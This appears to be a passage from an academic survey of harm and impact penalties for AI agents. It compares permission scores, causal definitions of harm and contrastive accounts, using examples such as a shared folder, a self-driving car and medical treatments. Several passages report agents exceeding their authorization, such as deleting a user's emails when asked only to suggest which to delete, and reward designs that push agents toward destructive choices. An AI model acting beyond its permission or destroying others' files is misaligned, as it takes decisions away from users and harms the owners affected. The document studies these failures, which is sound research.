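Suppose a user authorizes an agent to clear a shared folder. Every deletion in the folder then belongs to $A$, so the collateral damage is 0, whether the agent deletes one file that a stranger still needs or a hundred such files. The unreachability penalty is also the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, but it is at least greater than 0.

SABench and AuthorizationBench test agents that have already been trained, so the following example, in which an agent is trained with such a score as its penalty, is an inference. Suppose the folder contains a hundred files that other people need, clearing it earns 10 points, and moving the files to an archive takes extra time worth 1 point.

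| | Files lost | Total with permission penalty | Total with 0.1 points off per lost file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Archive everything | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the permission penalty, the agent deletes the files. Any saving of time, however small, makes it choose the more destructive of two permitted acts, as in the choice between the stone and the rock.

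On the entitlement account, the agent harms each owner of the deleted files, because the files belonged to other people who are entitled to keep them, even though the user permitted the deletions. The fault lies with the benchmarks, not the account, because they record only what the user authorized and leave out the owners' claims. A designer could narrow the permission to files whose owners agree, but the agent would still have no reason to archive those files rather than delete them.

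Permissions also have trouble with repetition. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* reports that duplicate payments exposed this limit in rules that list allowed actions and resources. A rule that lets an agent pay an invoice also lets it pay the same invoice twice, because the rule doesn't track past actions. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, address this by labeling each software tool with its effects. They define a run as safe only if the agent never repeats an action such as sending a payment, reads data before changing it, and gets the user's confirmation before doing anything irreversible. But once the user has confirmed a deletion, it counts as safe whatever it destroys.

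### Scoring permission and harm separately

One reply is that a permission score was never meant to measure harm, so a designer should use it alongside a harm measure. This reply relies on a distinction between harms and wrongs that Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) take from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg and defend in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*. A harm sets back someone's interests, while a wrong treats someone unjustly. If an automated system justifiably selects an employee for a layoff, it may harm her badly without wronging her. They add that harms that aren't wrongs can still call for a remedy.

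An agent can also exceed its permission without causing harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a user called Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent deletes some itself, all worthless promotions. She has lost nothing she wanted, but the agent has made a decision that was hers to make. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not. Testing only for harm would have missed the second group.

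With separate scores, the agent would maximize

$$r - \beta_p\, p - \beta_h\, h$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $p$ is the number of unauthorized changes and $h$ is the harm. In the shared folder, $p$ is 0 for both deleting and archiving, but $h$ is 100 for deleting, so the agent archives the files if $100\beta_h$ is more than 1. In Emily's inbox, $h$ is 0 and $p$ is positive, so the agent has a reason to leave the emails alone. I think this makes separate scoring clearly better than either score by itself.

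However, the harm score has to cover permitted acts. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* weights damage by how sensitive the affected data is, how severe the action is, how far the effects spread and how much recovery costs. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents that failed equally often differed 89-fold on this score. But the score applies only to unauthorized effects, so clearing the folder would still score 0. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores safety separately from task success, based on specific risks written into each task in advance rather than on permission. Even the best of 13 agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks without triggering one of these risks. This method again requires someone to foresee what could go wrong in each setting.

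A general harm score needs its own baseline. If $h$ measures the loss compared with what the user permitted, it again doesn't count the hundred files. If $h$ compares the outcome with inaction, the agent archives the files, but the robot in Dog Attack loses $2\beta_h$ for throwing the small stone and nothing for standing by. The robot then protects the child only if the task reward for doing so is larger than $2\beta_h$.

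## Can a causal or context-dependent definition of harm repair the failures?

A general harm score needs a comparison, and every reference point proposed so far gives the agent a bad incentive in some case. Some researchers have responded by changing the form of the comparison, using causal models to decide which consequences of an act count as harm. Others argue that no single comparison suits every act.

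### What would have happened to this patient

Richens and colleagues define harm with a *structural causal model*. In such a model, each variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and from background factors the model leaves unexplained.

Their model of the mild and risky drugs described earlier has three independent background factors. Half the patients are robust, 40% are resistant to the mild drug, and 20% are allergic to the risky one. An untreated patient lives if he is robust. A patient on the mild drug lives if he is robust or is not resistant to it, and a patient on the risky drug lives if he is not allergic to it.

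To find out what would have happened otherwise, we hold a patient's background factors fixed and change only the treatment. Suppose a patient took the risky drug and died. He must have been allergic, but we learn nothing about whether he was robust, so there is an even chance that he would have lived untreated, and the expected harm to him is 0.5. Before anyone knows the outcome, the expected harm is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, the figure given earlier.

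A clinical trial could not confirm this model, because it would show only that 80% of patients live with either drug and 50% live without treatment. For each drug, those rates are consistent with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2, since anywhere from none to all of the 20% who die on the drug could be people who would have lived untreated. Only the model's equations distinguish the two drugs, so an agent with the wrong equations could avoid the wrong drug.

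An overseer trying to check an agent's beliefs about harm faces a similar limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that an agent's behavior determines how much harm it expects from a decision only to within a range.

### Weighing harm against benefit

Richens and colleagues also define an expected benefit $b$, which counts the cases where the person does better than under the default action $\bar a$. They prove that

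$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a]$$

With no treatment as the default, the mild drug has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and the risky drug has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. Subtracting $\lambda h$ from expected utility, where $h$ is the harm, makes a unit of harm count $1 + \lambda$ times as much as a unit of benefit.

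One of their examples shows how this differs from simply avoiding risk. Alice has invested \$80 and expects a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed \$10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return her \$80. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade. If it is risk-averse enough, it cancels the investment, because the penalty includes the market's ups and downs. The starting-state baseline had the same fault, since it penalized changes that the agent didn't cause. With a harm penalty measured against leaving the investment alone, the assistant makes the trade when $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20.

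They also applied the penalty to data on aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, using a model of how symptoms respond to the dose that earlier researchers had fitted to randomized trials. The default was a dose of zero. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no harm penalty and 17.3 mg with $\lambda = 100$. Compared with the best dose without a penalty, giving up 0.2% of the average relief halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%. These percentages depend on the model's assumption that the same random factors would affect a patient at every dose, which no trial can check, because nobody can observe one patient at two doses under identical conditions.

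### Alice, Eve and the choice of path

When Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have, the harm by this definition is 0, because Bob loses them either way. To get a different verdict, Richens and colleagues separate the causal paths from Alice's theft to Bob. The theft affects him directly, and also by preventing Eve's theft. They block the path through Eve by comparing what happened with a case where Alice doesn't steal and Eve still doesn't either, just as she didn't in fact. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so Alice's *direct harm* to him is 1.

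They compare two stories to show that this doesn't suit every case. In one, Bob has \$2, and Alice steals \$1 from him, which stops Eve from stealing both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. In both, the best outcome for Bob has a value of 2, the outcome of Alice's act has a value of 1, and the outcome Eve would have caused has a value of 0.

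| | Total harm | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alice steals \$1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice shoots Bob | 0 | 1 |

The theft and the shooting have the same equations, but Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shoots Bob to stop Eve from torturing him. This choice depends on Alice's reasons, which are not in the equations. An agent penalized for total harm has no reason to leave the dollar alone, but penalizing direct harm instead gives it a reason to let Eve torture Bob.

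### Actual causation and a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that choosing the paths gives whoever builds the model too much freedom to tailor the result. They rely instead on *actual causation*, a formal account of when one particular event causes another. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have been different without the event, but this fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome, as Eve would have. On their account, an event is also a cause if, without it, the outcome would have been different with some other variables held at their actual values. Eve stole nothing. If we hold that fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft caused his loss.

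The definition also needs a *default utility* $d$, which is a level of well-being and need not be the result of any available action. Let $u(o)$ be the person's utility in outcome $o$. An act $a$ with outcome $o$ harms the person if

1. $u(o) < d$, and
2. for some alternative act $a'$, the choice of $a$ rather than $a'$ caused $o$ rather than some better outcome $o'$.

The act *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, $a'$ would have led to an outcome at least as good as $o$ with nothing held fixed. If the default is that Bob has his clubs, Alice strictly harms him, because he would have been no worse off without her theft.

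This definition can cover omissions, which an inaction baseline never penalizes. A household robot that leaves a dog hungry harms it if the dog's default is a full stomach, but not if the default is an empty one. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with two cases that have identical causal structures: Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, and he decides not to tip a waiter. They think withholding the tip plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a European country where he can't.

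### Bob and the fence

Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will hit that car in 8 seconds, but the system assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

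Suppose the default utility is 1, which is higher than the utility of hitting the fence. If we remove the turn into the fence but hold fixed that Bob's car did not hit the stationary car, Bob is unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash. Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues intend their definition to show what this disagreement is about without settling it.

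The definition from Richens and colleagues also depends on which options count. The figures below come from applying both definitions to the example, assuming that Bob is right about his driving whenever the model includes an alert.

| Definition | Alert not an option | Alert an option |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm, default of doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Total harm, default of alerting Bob | – | 0.5 |
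| Direct harm, default of doing nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual causation, default utility of 1 | harm, not strict | strict harm |

A penalty needs an amount of harm. Beckers and colleagues provide one in a companion paper, which Richens and colleagues summarize. It is the largest value of

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big)$$

over all the better outcomes $o'$ that meet the second condition. This can give the car a bad incentive. Let Bob's utility after hitting the fence be $x$ and suppose the car cannot usefully alert him. For steering into the fence, the contrast is an unhurt Bob, so the harm is $1 - x$. For doing nothing, the best contrast is the fence, so the harm is $x$. With $x = 0.5$, the two penalties are equal and give the car no reason to avoid the worse crash. With $x = 0.3$, the penalty is $0.7\beta$ for the fence and $0.3\beta$ for the worse crash, so the car does nothing.

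Penalizing only strict harm solves this problem, since steering into the fence then has a penalty of 0 and doing nothing has a penalty of $x\beta$. But the same rule lets Alice steal \$1 from Bob without a penalty, because Eve would otherwise have taken \$2. The theft and the turn into the fence have the same equations. In both cases, an act does some damage and so prevents greater damage. A formula that depends only on the equations and utilities must assign both acts the same penalty, so a designer who wants to forbid the theft and allow the turn into the fence has to add something else, such as the agent's reasons or a rule about property.

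A definition that holds variables fixed can also classify a harmless choice as harmful. In a case from Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, the rescue would have worked, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. It counts a failed rescue as harmless, because the soldier would have drowned without it. A robot penalized for harm under this definition would have a reason to attempt the useless rescue.

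The amount of computation is another obstacle. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect real models of harm to have few variables with few values. Richens and colleagues reply that even their own model of a single drug has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, object to a related definition, on which a treatment harms a patient if the outcome is worse than it would have been with the current standard treatment. They measure harm by the share of patients this applies to. Their example is a hypothetical set of treatments for tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 to 6:

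1. death within a year
2. tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
5. a cure with side effects
6. a cure without side effects

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for the other half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

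Suppose doctors switch treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients compared with no treatment and help the others, so the doctors switch. Weak antibiotics harm between a third and a half compared with strong ones, so the doctors switch again. But weak antibiotics harm between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients compared with no treatment, so two switches that each looked acceptable leave most patients worse off than if they had not been treated.

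Sawant and Stensrud constructed these numbers to produce a circle as clearly as possible. The circle appears because the measure counts people and ignores how much better or worse their outcomes are. It disappears if we measure the amount of harm, as Richens and colleagues do. The benefit of treatment B compared with A is the harm of A compared with B, so their theorem implies

$$h(B; A) - h(A; B) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid B]$$

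where $h(B; A)$ is the expected harm of B with A as the default. In any pair, the less harmful treatment is therefore the one with the higher expected utility, and a ranking by expected utility can't run in a circle.

The default still matters, as a penalty on the share of patients harmed shows. If the utility of each outcome is its rank, all three treatments have an average of 3.5, so only the penalty separates them. Suppose that how a patient does on one treatment is independent of how he would do on another. The shares harmed are then:

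| Default | None | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Strong | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Weak | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0 |

An agent with this penalty always picks the default. If the default is unavailable, it picks strong antibiotics in the first row, weak antibiotics in the second and no treatment in the third.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. This definition ranks treatments consistently, and a trial can measure expected utility. But the definition compares averages, so the risky drug does not count as harmful. The ranking also depends on the utilities assigned to outcomes. On one plausible scale, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. Another scale ranks the six outcomes in the same order but puts no treatment first and strong antibiotics last.

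### Training an agent to avoid harm

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a measure of this kind to train an agent that makes a series of decisions. In a small example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves half the patients worse off at each step than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the average harm rate.

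The agent's reward for action $a$ at time $t$ is

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot \Pr\big(Y_t(a) < Y_t(a') \mid X_t\big)$$

where $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome of action $a$, $X_t$ is the patient's current state, and $a'$ is a reference action chosen in advance. The designer can replace $a'$ with a whole reference policy. The method first estimates the harm rate from records of past decisions and subtracts the penalty from each recorded outcome. It then trains the agent on the adjusted records with a standard algorithm.

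Because records never show the same patient's outcome under two actions, the designer has to assume how strongly the two outcomes are correlated. The paper recommends trying several values. The table gives results for a correlation of 0 on a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients followed for 60 months, with one of four drug combinations as the reference.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
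| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Trained without a harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Trained with $\beta = 3$ | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Trained with $\beta = 7$ | 5.095 | 0.065 |

The strongest penalty cut the harm rate by about three-quarters and the outcome by about a sixth. Results for correlations of 0.5 and 1 were similar. Both columns are estimates from the synthetic records, since nobody treated patients with the trained policies.

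The comparison resembles the stepwise inaction baseline, with a drug combination in place of a noop, and has a similar weakness because it covers only the outcome at the current step. If a drug makes a patient resistant to treatment a year later, the harm rate doesn't include the resulting loss, because by then the patient is resistant under the reference action too. The penalty also treats a mild rash and a fatal reaction alike, because it counts how often patients do worse and not by how much. The paper's second measure, the harm value, does include the size of the loss.

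### Does the baseline return as the default?

One objection to all these definitions is that they only move the choice of baseline elsewhere. Both groups accept much of this objection. Richens and colleagues leave the user of the definition to supply the default action, just as a medical researcher has to decide what to compare a drug with. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default utility and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. The tip and golf club examples have the same equations, so only the default can distinguish them.

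The objection is right that a designer still has to choose, but causal models help in some ways that a baseline alone does not. In the investment example, they let the assistant separate its own effects from the market's. In the risky drug example, they let it take account of harm to individual patients that an average hides. Under actual causation, Alice also counts as the cause of Bob's loss when Eve is waiting as a backup thief, and the designer does not have to remove Eve from the world by hand.

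None of this resolves the questions about time from earlier sections. Richens and colleagues develop their definition for single actions and leave sequences of decisions as an extension. A designer who uses "doing nothing" as the default for a whole run must still decide whether it means doing nothing since the start or only at the current step, and the choice affects the red light and rescued vase examples much as before.

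An agent would also need the equations themselves, not just the predictions that an inaction baseline requires. It has to identify which background factors stay the same across alternatives, and even perfect predictions of each action's average results don't determine that.

### Giving up on a single baseline

Some philosophers, including Thomas Bontly and Robert Northcott, define harm explicitly relative to a contrast. On Bontly's account, which Beckers and colleagues use as their starting point, an event harms someone if the event rather than some contrasting event causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the first. On a contrastive view, "Did the car harm Bob?" is incomplete without an alternative for comparison. Steering into the fence harmed him compared with a successful alert, but not compared with doing nothing.

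A designer who has to write down one penalty could try to avoid choosing a contrast by always using the best available action. If $W(a)$ is a person's welfare after action $a$, the penalty is then

$$\beta\,\big(\max_{a'} W(a') - W(a)\big)$$

The maximum is the same for every action available at a given moment, so it cancels out when the agent compares them. This leaves a reward of $\beta W(a)$ for making the person as well off as possible. The agent would feed the dog and steer into the fence, but it would also have a reason to give golf clubs to anyone who wanted them. The penalty therefore rewards every improvement, although an impact penalty is supposed to discourage unnecessary changes.

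Like Klocksiem, Alastair Norcross appeals to context, arguing that the conversational context determines which alternative we compare an act with. For a designer, this means the same formula needs different defaults in different situations. Beckers and colleagues say in a footnote that their default utility should be a function of the context, though a single value is enough for their examples.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's rescue case shows the choice involved in specifying such a function. Veronica pulls Betty from a fast river and breaks her arm. Suppose Betty's utility is 0 if she drowns, 1 if she survives with a broken arm and 2 if she survives unhurt, and that a gentler rescue was possible. If the default utility is 0, because survival is all that matters in an emergency, neither a rescue nor letting Betty drown counts as a harm, and a rescue robot has no reason to be gentle. If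 the default is 2, the penalty is $2\beta$ for letting her drown, $\beta$ for the rough rescue and 0 for the gentle one, which is the right order. A verdict that suits a conversation about Veronica can therefore be a poor guide to training a robot. People also talk about harm after the event, when they know the situation, whereas a designer has to specify the function beforehand or rely on the agent to recognize the context.

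Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg criticize both causal and contrastive accounts using cases where the agent has more than two options. In one case, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, but he could also have left Batman alone. Under an account that compares the act with the closest alternative, spraying both eyes, the Joker did not harm Batman. Beckers and colleagues reply that their definition allows a comparison with any alternative, so the Joker did harm him.

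In another case, Barney can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. He takes only A, which partly cures him. Both pills would have cured him completely, and without A he would not have been cured at all. Taking A did not harm him, even though a complete cure would have been better. Beckers and colleagues avoid wrongly counting A as harmful by comparing the partial cure only with outcomes in which he doesn't take A. The range of alternatives their definition considers has to fall somewhere between the closest one alone and every better outcome imaginable, and these two cases show the limits on either side.

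Johansson and Risberg have also proposed that an event harms someone if and only if it negatively influences their well-being. This definition doesn't include a baseline, so a counterexample to a particular baseline does not refute it. But to calculate a penalty from it, a designer would need a way to measure negative influence, and the obvious ways involve comparison with a baseline.

In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, Ben Bradley calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved notions. Moral philosophers would then have to reconsider principles such as "do no harm." An AI designer would lose much less, because a penalty can refer directly to a patient's expected loss of health, a broken promise or a file that its owner can no longer recover. Each of these still needs a baseline, but the baselines can differ. The designer could compare the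 patient's expected health with what it would be without treatment, the agent's conduct with what it agreed to do, and the folder's contents with those at the start.
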